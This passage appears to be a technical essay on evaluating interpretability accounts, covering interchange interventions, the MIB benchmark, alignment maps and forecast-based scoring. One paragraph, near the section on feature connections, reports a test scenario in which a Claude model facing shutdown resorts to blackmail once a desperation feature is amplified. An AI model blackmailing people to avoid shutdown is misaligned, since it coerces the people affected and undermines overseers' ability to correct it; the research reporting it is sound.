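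*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2025) develops the theory and uses it to describe activation patching, circuit analysis, SAEs, steering and several other methods in common terms. If this account is right, a disagreement over whether a circuit or a list of features better explains a model's behaviour is often about which units play which role in an algorithm, and an experiment can test that.

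### Swapping the carry in an addition

The second track of the *MIB* benchmark scores methods this way, and two-digit addition is one of its tests. The hypothesis is that a language model adds as children learn to at school. The algorithm adds the two ones digits and sets a variable, the *carry*, to 1 if the sum is 10 or more and to 0 otherwise. It then adds the carry to the two tens digits. The test has four steps:

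1. Run the algorithm on the *base* input, 17 + 25. The ones digits sum to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42.
2. Run it on the *counterfactual* input, 30 + 47. The ones digits sum to 7, so the carry is 0 and the answer is 77.
3. Run it on the base again, but force the carry to be 0. The tens digit is now 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the ones digit is still 2, so the answer is 32.
4. Do the same to the network. Record the units that supposedly hold the carry while the network reads 30 + 47, copy their values into its run on 17 + 25, and see whether it answers 32.

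This double swap is an *interchange intervention*. The wrong answer, 32, is useful because neither input would normally produce it. If the units have no influence, the network will still answer 42, and if they hold the complete answer, it will answer 77. If they hold the last digit of the answer but not the carry, it will answer 47, and if they hold both, it will answer 37. So one swap can distinguish several hypotheses about the same units, all of which are compatible with a model that adds perfectly.

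*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow X(c)}(b) = \mathcal{N}_{\Pi \leftarrow \Pi(c)}(b)\big].$$

Here $D$ is a set of input pairs, each made up of a base $b$ and a counterfactual $c$. $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, $\mathcal{N}$ is the network, $X$ is the variable and $\Pi$ is the set of units assigned to it. The subscript $X \leftarrow X(c)$ means that $X$ takes the value it has on input $c$. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't.

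Before any intervention, MIB drops every pair in which the model gets the base or the counterfactual wrong. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but IIA then measures only how well an algorithm explains the model's correct answers. Under this rule, the agreement errors that the three-step algorithm fails to predict wouldn't count against it.

### Telling the position of an answer from its letter

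The choice of counterfactuals matters as much as the choice of algorithm, as MIB's multiple-choice questions show. A typical question states that a box is brown, asks for its colour, and lists four options: A is gray, B is black, C is white and D is brown. Mueller and colleagues hypothesise that the model first finds the position of the right option (here, fourth) and then looks up the letter at that position. Ordinary accuracy can't test this hypothesis, because a model that found the letter directly would give the same answers.

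In an example I made up, the counterfactual question lists its options under the letters K, L, M and N and puts brown second, so its answer is L. If we swap in its value for the position variable, the algorithm looks up the second option in the base question and answers B. If we swap in its value for the letter variable, the algorithm answers L. If the chosen units have no effect, the network will still answer D.

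Simpler counterfactuals would be less informative. If the second question kept the letters A to D and only moved brown to second place, swapping either variable would give B. If it changed the letters but left brown in fourth place, swapping the position would give D, the same result as swapping units that do nothing. MIB includes both of these kinds of pair, as well as pairs that change position and letters together. Only pairs that change both give a different answer for each of the three swaps (position, letter, and units that do nothing).

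### Finding units to swap

The components of a network aren't labelled with variables such as "carry", so a method has to include a proposed *alignment map*, a rule for matching activations to variables. The map usually rewrites an activation vector in new coordinates, then assigns some of those coordinates to each variable. The rewriting has to be reversible because the experimenter must turn the edited coordinates back into activations before the network can continue running.

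*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns the coordinates. It looks for a subspace, meaning a set of directions, such that swapping only the part of the activation that lies in the subspace has the effect that the algorithm predicts. If $\mathbf{h}_b$ and $\mathbf{h}_c$ are the activations on the base and the counterfactual, and $\mathbf{P}$ is the projection onto the subspace, the network continues from

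$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}_b + \mathbf{P}(\mathbf{h}_c - \mathbf{h}_b).$$

For example, suppose two neurons have values $(3,1)$ on the base and $(1,5)$ on the counterfactual, and the subspace is the direction $(1,1)$. The base splits into $(2,2)$ along that direction and $(1,-1)$ perpendicular to it, while the counterfactual splits into $(3,3)$ and $(-2,2)$. The swap replaces the base's $(2,2)$ with the counterfactual's $(3,3)$ and keeps the base's $(1,-1)$, which gives $(3,3) + (1,-1) = (4,2)$. Neither neuron has a value it had in either run, so copying whole neurons could not have produced this result.

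DAS starts from random directions. For each pair of inputs, it makes the swap, compares the network's output with the algorithm's, and adjusts the directions by gradient descent to bring the two outputs closer. The network's weights don't change. The experimenter chooses in advance how many dimensions to use for the variable.

The other methods in MIB start from a fixed list of units and learn a *mask*, which is a yes-or-no choice for each unit about whether to include it in the swap. Mueller and colleagues train masks over three lists:

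- the plain coordinates of the activation vector;
- its principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most;
- SAE features from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope.

As a baseline, they also swap the whole vector.

In most of these tests, the plain coordinates are those of the residual stream, not the hidden MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues studied.

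### What the benchmark found

The table gives IIA in percent for some *MIB* tasks. The first number in each cell is the average over layers, and the number in brackets is for the best layer.

| Method | Letter, Gemma-2 | Position, Gemma-2 | Position, Llama-3.1 | Carry, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 95 (100) | 79 (96) | 78 (93) | 31 (37) | 52 (66) |
| Mask over coordinates | 89 (100) | 56 (76) | 57 (66) | 33 (45) | 52 (64) |
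| Mask over principal components | 63 (79) | 55 (74) | 65 (76) | 33 (45) | 47 (61) |
| Mask over SAE features | 76 (89) | 48 (57) | 56 (66) | 32 (46) | 41 (60) |
| Whole vector | 62 (100) | 43 (69) | 49 (69) | 30 (36) | 35 (46) |

The methods' scores differ clearly on the multiple-choice questions. For the position in Gemma-2, average scores range from 43 to 79, and DAS reaches 96 in its best layer. This is fairly strong evidence that the model has something like a position variable that researchers can change independently of the letter. The best-layer scores for the letter are much less informative, because swapping the whole vector also scores 100. Presumably the model has computed its answer by some layer, so copying the whole vector there copies the answer too.

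Averaging across layers can also understate how well a method works, because a variable may exist in only a few layers, between where the model computes it and where it uses it. A method that found the variable perfectly in those layers and nowhere else would have a low average.

For the carry in Gemma-2, all five methods average between 30 and 33, so the test barely distinguishes them. Mueller and colleagues describe these results as being at chance, which we can estimate from how they chose the pairs. Half of the counterfactuals are random, and about half of those leave the carry unchanged. The other half of the counterfactuals always require a new answer, as when 11 + 71 is the counterfactual for 17 + 75, where the tens digits match but the carry drops from 1 to 0. (The paper also describes these pairs as leaving the carry unchanged, but this example from the paper changes it.) An intervention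 with no effect would therefore agree with the algorithm on about a quarter of the pairs, and scores in the low thirties are only a little better.

We can learn little from such a result about the methods, or even about the algorithm. Gemma-2 may have no carry variable, or it may have one that these methods missed, either because they were applied at the wrong token or because no fixed set of directions captures how the model encodes the carry. Mueller and colleagues suspect that tokenization plays a part, since Gemma-2 splits a number into digits while Llama-3.1 treats a two-digit number as one token. In Llama-3.1 the averages vary more widely, from 35 to 52, but DAS only ties with the mask over plain coordinates.

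RAVEL, a set of questions about cities, is a better test of whether a method can change one variable without changing the others. The algorithm stores a city's country, continent and language separately. If the base city is Paris and the counterfactual is Tokyo, swapping the continent should make the model place Paris in Asia, but it should still answer French when asked about the language. Half of the base prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half about another one. In Gemma-2, DAS averages 75 for continent, 57 for country and 63 for language. The masks score between 48 and 64, and swapping the whole vector scores 46 to 49, as we'd expect from a method that changes either everything or nothing.

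On IOI, Mueller and colleagues' algorithm predicts the size of GPT-2's logit difference from two signals, the position and identity of the repeated name, so the score is a squared error and lower is better. For position, DAS has an error of 1.93, against 2.00 for principal components and 2.26 for whole attention heads. For identity, principal components do slightly better than DAS, at 2.18 against 2.19. Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS consistently gives the best results, which is true of most of the table, but not of the identity signal on IOI or the carry in Gemma-2.

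### Is the comparison with DAS fair?

DAS is the only method here that uses the algorithm's answers to build its units. It searches every direction in the space for the ones that raise the score, while principal components and SAE features are computed without reference to a position variable. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that this makes DAS's lead unsurprising. Because the table compares a general description of Gemma-2 with units built for one question, it doesn't show that SAEs describe the model badly.

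I think the DAS score is better read as an estimate of the best score a linear subspace of that size could reach. If DAS scores 79 and SAE features score 48, some subspace behaves much like the position variable, and the mask found no selection of SAE features that comes close to it. The estimate is a lower bound, because DAS training can also fail to find the best subspace.

Comparing the three masks with each other is fairer. They also learn from the algorithm's answers, but each can only choose from a fixed list, and all three use the same selection procedure. SAE features still do no better than plain coordinates. They score 8 points lower on the position in Gemma-2. On the position in ARC's easy science questions, they score 9 points lower in Gemma-2 and 14 points lower in Llama-3.1. On RAVEL in Gemma-2, the two are within 2 points of each other.

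This result is a problem for the claim that SAEs find the model's own variables. It's weaker evidence against SAEs in general, because it covers only particular public SAEs and variables that researchers named in advance. An SAE could represent a position variable as many narrow features, such as one for each combination of position and topic. A mask would then have to find all of them, and it might miss some because the multiple-choice task has only about a hundred training questions.

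### The 2025 shared task

Hirlimann and colleagues entered the causal-variable track of the BlackboxNLP shared task with two extensions of DAS. The first passes the features through a small neural network during training, so that the method can detect signals that don't lie along separate directions. The second only applies a squashing function, tanh, to the features. Arad and colleagues report the results.

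On RAVEL in Llama-3.1, both versions clearly improved on DAS. The simpler version averaged 84 for continent (75 for DAS), 70 for country (58) and 72 for language (63), and the version with the network was within a point of the simpler one on each. The gains on multiple choice were small. For the position in Llama-3.1, the version with the network scored 81 and DAS scored 77. There was no gain on the carry, where the simpler version scored 53 and DAS scored 54.

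Small differences in these tables deserve little weight. The mask over principal components scored 47 on the carry in Llama-3.1 in MIB but 37 in the shared task's results, and its score for the multiple-choice position fell from 65 to 53. The private test set for multiple choice has only 50 questions. The gain of 9 to 12 points on RAVEL is more convincing than the gain of 4 on multiple choice, because RAVEL has 1,000 test examples and the gain appears for all three attributes.

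Arad and colleagues also raise a more serious doubt about the improvement, that a sufficiently flexible method might learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. Since the extra network is only present during training, it's not obvious how far this doubt applies to the finished map, but they ask for more validation before anyone trusts the scores.

### With a flexible enough map, any algorithm fits

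The theory behind that doubt comes from Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the alignment map to be linear. They prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then every algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of every network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

- The inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text.
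- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce identical activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that this almost surely holds for a transformer with random weights, if its numbers have unlimited precision.
- At every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and coordinates to give every variable in the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one left over in each layer.
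- The network solves the task.

These are mild conditions for a language model, although the third can fail in models with a very large vocabulary.

The proof constructs a map that rewrites the activations so that each new coordinate, taken alone, identifies the whole input. In the addition example, the coordinate assigned to the carry holds a code for "30 + 47" or "17 + 25" instead of just 0 or 1. When the experimenter swaps it, that coordinate encodes 30 + 47 while the others encode 17 + 25. No ordinary input produces this mixture, so we are free to choose which activation the map turns it back into, and we choose one that makes the network answer 32. Uncountably many activations lead to each answer and there are only countably many mixtures, so every mixture can have its own activation and the map stays reversible.

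This works even if the network never computes a carry, because the map contains the right answer for every swap, like a lookup table. The same method would work for an algorithm that stores the first number instead of a carry. Under that algorithm, the swap should give 30 + 25 = 55, and we could build another map that produces 55. Both algorithms would then have an IIA of 100 percent on the same network.

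Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem shows that the map exists, but not that it can be learned from a limited number of examples. To test whether it can, they compared three kinds of map: one that leaves the activations unchanged and picks out neurons, a linear map of the sort DAS uses, and a reversible neural network whose size they could vary.

Their first task takes four short vectors and asks whether the first two match if and only if the last two match. On a small trained network, linear maps found the two intermediate comparisons in the early layers but did much worse in the third. With the non-linear map this pattern disappeared, and IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. A researcher using linear maps would have concluded that the comparisons are easy to locate early on and hard to locate later, and that conclusion depends on the map.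 The most complex map also reached more than 80 percent on a network with random weights. (The answer is yes or no, so guessing should get about 50.)

The second task was IOI, with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the order is ABBA and the answer is "Juana". Changing the variable to ABAB should change the answer to "Kristi". With a non-linear map, IIA was 100 percent on untrained models of every size. These models have random weights and can't do the task, so there was no learned mechanism to find. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

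The largest of these models began to do IOI only around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA throughout training, including before that point. A linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's own performance and was close to perfect only at the end.

Some results are less damaging. One algorithm for the first task, which copies the first vector and computes the answer from it, stayed at about 50 percent under every kind of map. By the theorem, a perfect map should exist, but Sutter and colleagues think their reversible network was too small to represent it. More importantly, when they trained the IOI map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. The map had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to read the order. It did generalise to new sentences with the training names, so an ordinary held-out test set would not have exposed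 the problem.

### What could justify a restriction?

One response is to restrict the map. The theorem doesn't apply to linear maps, which all of MIB's methods except the SAEs use, so it doesn't make those methods' scores meaningless. But the restriction needs justification, because IIA then depends on an assumption about how networks store information.

One possible assumption is the *linear representation hypothesis*, which says that networks encode properties in linear subspaces. If a researcher has independent reasons to believe this about the variable in question, Sutter and colleagues think linear maps may be sensible. High IIA under a linear map can't be the main reason to believe it, since the method assumed linearity from the start. Their training curves seem to favour the hypothesis, because the linear map improved as the model did, but they admit that they can't turn this intuition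 into an argument. Even linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they can learn part of the task too.

Sutter and colleagues also cite evidence that some information is not linear in the simplest sense, such as days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix. DAS can still accommodate structures like these. The circle, for example, lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, so swapping the whole plane swaps the day. Variables that have no subspace of their own are harder for DAS to handle.

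If linearity is in doubt, a researcher can report IIA for maps of increasing complexity and see how complex a map each network needs. In the largest Pythia model, simpler maps became sufficient as training went on, as we would expect if the model were gradually building the variable. But nobody knows how to weigh accuracy against complexity. Researchers had the same problem with *probes*, small models trained to predict a property from activations, because a powerful probe can memorise the property even if the network never uses it. They proposed several measures but never agreed on one.

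Controls are more practical. If the same kind of map gets 100 percent on an untrained network, then 100 percent on the trained one is not evidence of a mechanism, and a fair comparison between accounts should at least report both numbers. Testing on new names or numbers also helps. MIB already does this for IOI, since its private test set uses names and objects that don't occur in the public data. Such a test can't guarantee that a map is right, because an abstraction can hold on every input tested and fail on the next one, as a participant pointed out in a LessWrong discussion of a "small foundational puzzle" for causal theories of interpretability. But a map that works like a lookup table is likely to fail the test, as the one in the IOI experiment did.

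Even after these checks, several algorithms may fit the same network perfectly, and a swap in a learned subspace may work by activating a pathway that is normally inactive.

*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes taking constraints from linguistics, which has independently motivated rules and features, such as vowel harmony, the rule in some languages that the vowels within a word must match. This would help researchers choose an algorithm, because they would test variables that linguists already have reasons to believe in. But it wouldn't restrict the map enough, because the theorem also covers sensible algorithms, so a sufficiently flexible map could find vowel harmony in a network that has never learned it.

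## Judging accounts by the effects they predict in advance

In the IOI experiment, Sutter and colleagues' flexible alignment maps failed on new names. An account in any vocabulary can fail in the same way, because researchers who already know the results can move a threshold, add a component or reword a feature's description until the account fits. They can't do this with results they haven't seen, which is the main argument for giving an account credit only for its forecasts. A forecast here is a prediction of what the network will do on a new input, or after a new intervention, made by someone who has the account but hasn't seen the result.

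An account can produce a forecast whatever units it uses, just as it can be given a faithfulness score. Forecasts can also distinguish between accounts that fit the old data equally well. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about a model's internals should be predictive as well as falsifiable and reproducible. They imagine a translation model that turns "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with a masculine "El doctor". In its toy training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that produces the masculine article might represent "doctor" or "male", and every training sentence fits both readings. Only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. A sentence about a male nurse would tell them apart, because the neuron should be active if it represents "male" and inactive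 if it represents "doctor".

A faithfulness test measures whether an account preserves the network's outputs, not whether it predicts them. The account only determines which parts stay switched on, and the network then computes the outputs, so a bare list of neurons can score well without supporting many predictions. Interchange interventions come closer to testing prediction, because the algorithm determines the expected answer before the swap. They count as advance predictions if the test includes only names or numbers that were not used to train the alignment map.

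### A protocol

A fair comparison between accounts needs five things:

1. **A fixed list of experiments.** Someone chooses the interventions and new inputs without looking at the accounts, and keeps the results hidden.
2. **A predictor.** A person or a language model reads one account and a description of each experiment, and commits to a forecast.
3. **Equal information.** Every account gets the same length limit and comes with the same background facts about the network.
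4. **A baseline.** The same predictor forecasts the same experiments with no information about the network's internals.
5. **Probabilities.** The predictor says how likely each result is, and a scoring rule compares these numbers with what happened.

The experiments can take place before the forecasts, as long as neither the predictor nor the people who wrote the accounts had access to the results.

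Without the baseline, every account would look excellent on the agreement example, because anyone who speaks English and knows that language models are good at grammar can predict "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". The accounts only help where common sense predicts poorly, as with the sentences that pythia-1b gets wrong or an intervention on one attention head. The list also has to be fair to all the vocabularies, which is difficult when an intervention in one set of units is stronger than its counterpart in another.

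Some accounts predict effects without a reader to interpret them, so the result doesn't depend on a reader's skill or care. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes advance prediction in its definition of an interpretable model. Under this definition, an attribution (a set of scores for how much each part contributed to an output) has to imply how far an intervention will move the output's logit, and researchers calculate this before they run the altered network. If $\hat{\Delta}$ is the calculated change and $\Delta$ the observed one, the attribution passes when $|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$, where $\xi$ is a tolerance fixed in advance. This test works only for accounts that produce numbers.

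### Scoring probabilities

A right-or-wrong score treats forecasts of 90 percent and 60 percent alike, because both make the effect more likely than not. The *logarithmic score* distinguishes them by using the probability itself. If the predictor gives the effect a probability $p$, the loss is $-\ln p$ when the effect occurs and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it doesn't. A lower loss is better.

Suppose that one account leads the predictor to say 0.9 and another leads it to say 0.6:

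| Forecast | Loss if the effect occurs | Loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.916 |

The confident forecast's loss is 0.406 lower than the cautious one's when it is right and 1.387 higher when it is wrong. Over many experiments, its average loss is lower only if the effect occurs more than about 77 percent of the time. At 75 percent, the average losses are 0.65 for the confident forecasts and 0.61 for the cautious ones. The best forecast would be 0.75, with an average loss of 0.56. In general, predictors minimise their expected loss by stating the probability they believe, so they have no reason to exaggerate.

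A predictor that always gives a probability of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.693. An account that lowers the loss to 0.65 is only slightly better than that baseline, and it is worse than a baseline with a loss of 0.60. A forecast of exactly 0 or 1 has an infinite loss if it is wrong, so experimenters have to limit the probabilities to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99.

In the experiments described below, predictors give rankings or yes-or-no answers rather than probabilities. These answers can show that one account is more useful than another, but not whether an account makes people overconfident.

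### Which of these features changes the answer?

Researchers usually describe an SAE feature from text on which it is active, then check whether the description predicts when the feature is active elsewhere. These descriptions weren't written to forecast the feature's effects. As Shi and colleagues point out, a description can pass this check even if the network never uses the feature.

A feature can also have a clear effect but no simple description in terms of its inputs. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words to do with reputation. They proposed *intervention scoring* for such cases. It compares text that Gemma generated while the feature was altered with text it generated normally. The score is how much more probability a language model assigns to the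 feature's description after the first text than after the second. Real descriptions scored higher than randomly assigned ones. On average, features whose activity was hard to describe had effects that were slightly easier to describe. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that in Gemma 2, features with clear inputs tend to be in the early layers and features with clear effects in the later ones.

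In *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), Anthropic researchers Goel, Kauvar and Turner test whether a feature's connections help to forecast its effect. They start with the question "What is the color of grass?" and two cross-layer transcoder features, A and B. Both features are in the middle layers, are active on the word "green" and directly promote green-related words. Suppressing feature B changes the answer from green to red, while suppressing feature A changes nothing.

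Feature A feeds most strongly into features for parts of hexadecimal colour codes, such as the next digit in "#6dbe5b". Feature B feeds into features for naming colours in several languages, including one that makes the model say "green". Goel and colleagues reasoned that feature A should matter if the question asked for a code. When they asked for the hex value of green and suppressed feature A, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

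To see whether this works more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five features. The features in a group look alike by the usual descriptions, but suppressing only one of them changes the model's answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7, one of Anthropic's language models, ranked the candidates in each group from most to least likely to be that one. It did this with four different sets of information, drawn from three sources:

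- *top activating examples*, the pieces of text on which the feature is most active;
- *top unembeds*, the words whose logits the feature raises directly;
- *downstream features*, the later features it connects to most strongly, ranked by the weight of the connection and by how the two features are active together on real text.

The score is the *normalised rank* of the correct feature,

$$\frac{\text{rank} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1},$$

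which is 0 if Opus puts it first and 1 if Opus puts it last. In a group of five, second place scores 0.25. Random ranking averages 0.5 for a group of any size. That is also the right baseline for a predictor without descriptions, because Goel and colleagues put the correct feature in each position in the list exactly twice, so position gives nothing away.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank (lower is better) |
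|---|---|
| Top activating examples | 0.457 |
| Activating examples and unembeds | 0.446 |
| Activating examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Predictions from the usual descriptions were barely better than guessing. Adding the unembeds to the activating examples improved the score by 0.011, while adding downstream features improved it by 0.076. The predictor, features and prompts stayed the same, so the improvement comes from the added information. This supports the idea that an account of a feature predicts its effects better when it includes part of a circuit. The improvement from downstream features is unlikely to come just from giving Opus more to read, since the unembeds did that too and hardly helped.

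The forecasts were still poor in absolute terms. A score of 0.355 means the correct feature would rank, on average, between second and third out of five.

The sample is also very small, with only ten cases. Opus ranked each group six to ten times, but those are repeated judgments of the same few features. If the correct feature in a single group moved from last place to first, the average would change by roughly 0.1, which is more than the improvement from adding downstream features. Goel and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and they ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

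The choice of groups also affects the results. Every group contains features that the usual descriptions fail to tell apart, so those descriptions were bound to do badly. Connections could have a much smaller advantage on a random sample of features. Each group also has exactly one correct answer, but someone investigating a real model doesn't know whether one feature, several or none will have an effect.

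Goel and colleagues report a case closer to such an investigation. In a test scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 learns that it is about to be shut down and has material it could use to blackmail the person responsible. It generally recognises the test and refuses. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections suggesting that it was involved in acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Amplifying that feature made the model resort to blackmail, while amplifying the others had no effect.

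### Forecasting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Accounts can also be tested by predicting how a model will behave on new inputs, instead of under new interventions. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's internals on familiar data reveal which rule it will follow on unfamiliar data. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets, using examples that fit two rules equally well. One rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The other also requires correct nesting, so that no bracket closes before its partner opens. The string "())(" passes the first rule and fails the second, and the training data contained no strings like it. All the models classified the familiar strings almost perfectly, but they differed in how they classified the unfamiliar ones.

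Li and colleagues based their forecast on where each attention head attends when the model reaches the end of a familiar string. In some models, a head separates the positions where too many brackets have closed from all the others. They call this a *hierarchical head* and predict that a model with one will follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head mostly followed the rule on unfamiliar strings. The head was present in 68 percent of the models that followed the rule, so its absence is much weaker evidence that a model will not follow it.

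They then compared this forecast with two other methods. The first was a baseline that used no internals, only the model's depth, width and weight decay (a training setting). The second used general attention statistics that were not specific to nesting. Each method was scored by the probability that it ranks a random nesting model above a random non-nesting model, where 0.5 is chance.

| Information used | New models, familiar settings | New models, unfamiliar settings |
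|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the new models had the same mix of settings as the old ones, the baseline predicted better than the internals did. Depth and weight decay strongly influence which rule a model learns, so looking inside was unnecessary. When Li and colleagues held out all models with a particular combination of depth and weight decay, the baseline fell almost to chance, while the internals were still informative. An experimenter who ran only one of these comparisons could have concluded that interpretability is useless for prediction or that it is essential, depending on which one they ran.

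A second experiment used 79 models that turn English statements into questions. The forecast relies on whether a model has a head that attends to the main clause's auxiliary verb. Li and colleagues' figures imply that about 76 percent of the models with this head followed the grammatical rule on unfamiliar sentences, against 40 percent of those without it, so the forecast is informative but far from certain.

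Some models behaved on unfamiliar strings in ways they never did on familiar ones. Eighteen of the one-layer models classified unfamiliar strings by the first bracket alone, which would have misclassified half of the negative examples in their training data. An account based only on familiar inputs has no obvious way to predict this.

A forecast can also be right for the wrong reason. When Li and colleagues removed the auxiliary-verb heads' attention patterns, the models' behaviour on unfamiliar sentences changed by less than one percentage point. The forecast had supported the claim that the model follows the grammatical rule, but the claim that it does so by means of this head would have failed. In the bracket models, when hierarchical heads were grouped by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings, removing the attention patterns of one type made the models follow the nesting rule more often.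 When the heads were grouped by familiar data, as in the forecast, removing either type tended to make the models follow the rule less often.

Li and colleagues accept the distinction between prediction and mechanism, and say they aim to predict behaviour rather than find its true cause. Whether predictive success is enough to make an account adequate is a philosophical question. The protocol should score forecasts about inputs and forecasts about interventions separately, because an account can do well on one and badly on the other.

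Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, reach a more favourable conclusion about causal features. They predict whether a language model's answers will be correct on tasks such as symbol manipulation and knowledge retrieval. On unfamiliar inputs, features with a causal role in the behaviour predicted correctness better than features chosen without regard to cause. The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues predict which rule a whole model follows by comparing it with many others, while Huang and colleagues predict whether individual answers will be correct. Li and colleagues' approach is harder to apply to large models, since nobody can train hundreds of copies of one to see which internal patterns go with which behaviour.

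*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) announces a competition that applies this kind of forecast to much larger models. The organisers take olympiad-level mathematics problems that a model has solved and generate variants with a different answer but the same underlying reasoning. Entrants have to predict whether the model will still be right on most of the variants. The organisers plan a hidden test set of 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models, or about 240 cases. On a sample from one model, a classifier trained on the model's activations was right 58 percent of the time, and one that used the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Both results are starting points with wide margins of error. Entrants may use the models' behaviour as well as their internals, so a winning entry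 wouldn't automatically be a success for interpretability.

### The account or its reader?

One objection to this test is that a forecast depends on the predictor's skill as well as the account, so a bad account can do well and a good one can fail. An account written in plain English may also beat a more accurate one written as a table of weights because it is easier to read.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, with and without explanations of how the classifiers worked. Half of the test cases were ones the classifier got wrong, so a predictor that always gave the true label would score 0.5. Given the class names but no explanation, the models scored above 0.7 on several datasets. They apparently classified the texts themselves and made many of the same mistakes as the classifiers.

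Explanations added little when the predictor could classify the texts itself. For one set of biographies, one explanation linked "dentist" to words like "teeth" and "D.D.S.", and another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against that class. Their average scores were identical. The usual remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 0", so that the predictor has to learn from the explanation. With these labels, the best explanation in the test only revealed which name belonged to which label. It contained no information about how the classifier worked, but it let the predictor go back to classifying the texts itself.

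The standard reply is to hold the predictor fixed and measure only what the account adds. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, do this for explanations that language models give of their own answers. A model might say whether a patient has heart disease and why. A predictor then sees a patient who differs in one or two respects and forecasts the model's answer, once without the explanation and once with it. If $a_0$ is its accuracy without the explanation and $a_1$ its accuracy with it, the *normalised simulatability gain* is

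$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0},$$

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. Going from 70 to 80 percent gives $0.1/0.3$, or about a third. Across 18 models, 7,000 pairs of cases and five predictors, the gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent.

Mayne and colleagues also swapped each explanation for one by a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell only slightly, from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0 to 33.2 percent for Gemma 3, so roughly nine-tenths of the benefit didn't depend on which model wrote the explanation. This may be because the models reason in similar ways, so that one model's explanation is partly true of another, or because any sensible explanation helps the predictor think about the case. Either way, comparing against no explanation overstates how much the predictor learned about the model being explained. Tests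 of interpretability accounts could use the same control by giving the predictor an account of a different network that behaves in the same way.

Holding the predictor fixed removes differences in general ability, but a predictor may still be better at using one kind of account than another. In Poché and colleagues' experiments, three predictors gained a little from explanations and a fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the reverse pattern. They recommend using several predictors and reporting their results separately. If the same account ranks first with all of them, its advantage is less likely to come from suiting one particular predictor. If the order changes, the ranking depends on the predictor as well as the account. Their predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so a stronger predictor might make better use of the same explanations.

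Before-and-after comparisons are harder to control when the judges are people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has both human and language-model judges forecast a model's answers before and after seeing its explanation. A language model can make the second forecast with no memory of the first, but a person can't, so some of a person's improvement may come from thinking about the question twice. Showing the explanation to a separate group avoids this, but detecting a small gain then takes more participants.

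A defender of this view can also accept part of the objection. If two accounts are equally accurate but people can forecast with only one of them, anyone who needs to anticipate what a model will do has a good reason to prefer that account, but this isn't a reason to think the other is false.

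## Equal scores and incompatible mechanisms

Two accounts that describe different mechanisms can imply the same forecasts and can also tie on faithfulness and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Statisticians call a quantity not *identifiable* when the available evidence fits several values equally well. According to the fourth view, mechanisms inside neural networks are usually not identifiable.

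Every test so far compares outputs over some list of inputs and interventions. If two accounts imply the same output for everything on the list, more careful testing won't distinguish them. So it matters how often such ties occur and whether a longer list would break them.

### Two accounts of exclusive or

Exclusive or (XOR) takes two binary inputs, $a$ and $b$, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Here are two invented accounts of a network that computes it:

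- Account A has the variables P = $a$ or $b$, and Q = $a$ and $b$. The output is P and not Q.
- Account B has the variables R = $a$ and not $b$, and S = $b$ and not $a$. The output is R or S.

Both accounts give 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. These are the only inputs, so nobody can tell the accounts apart by observing the intact network.

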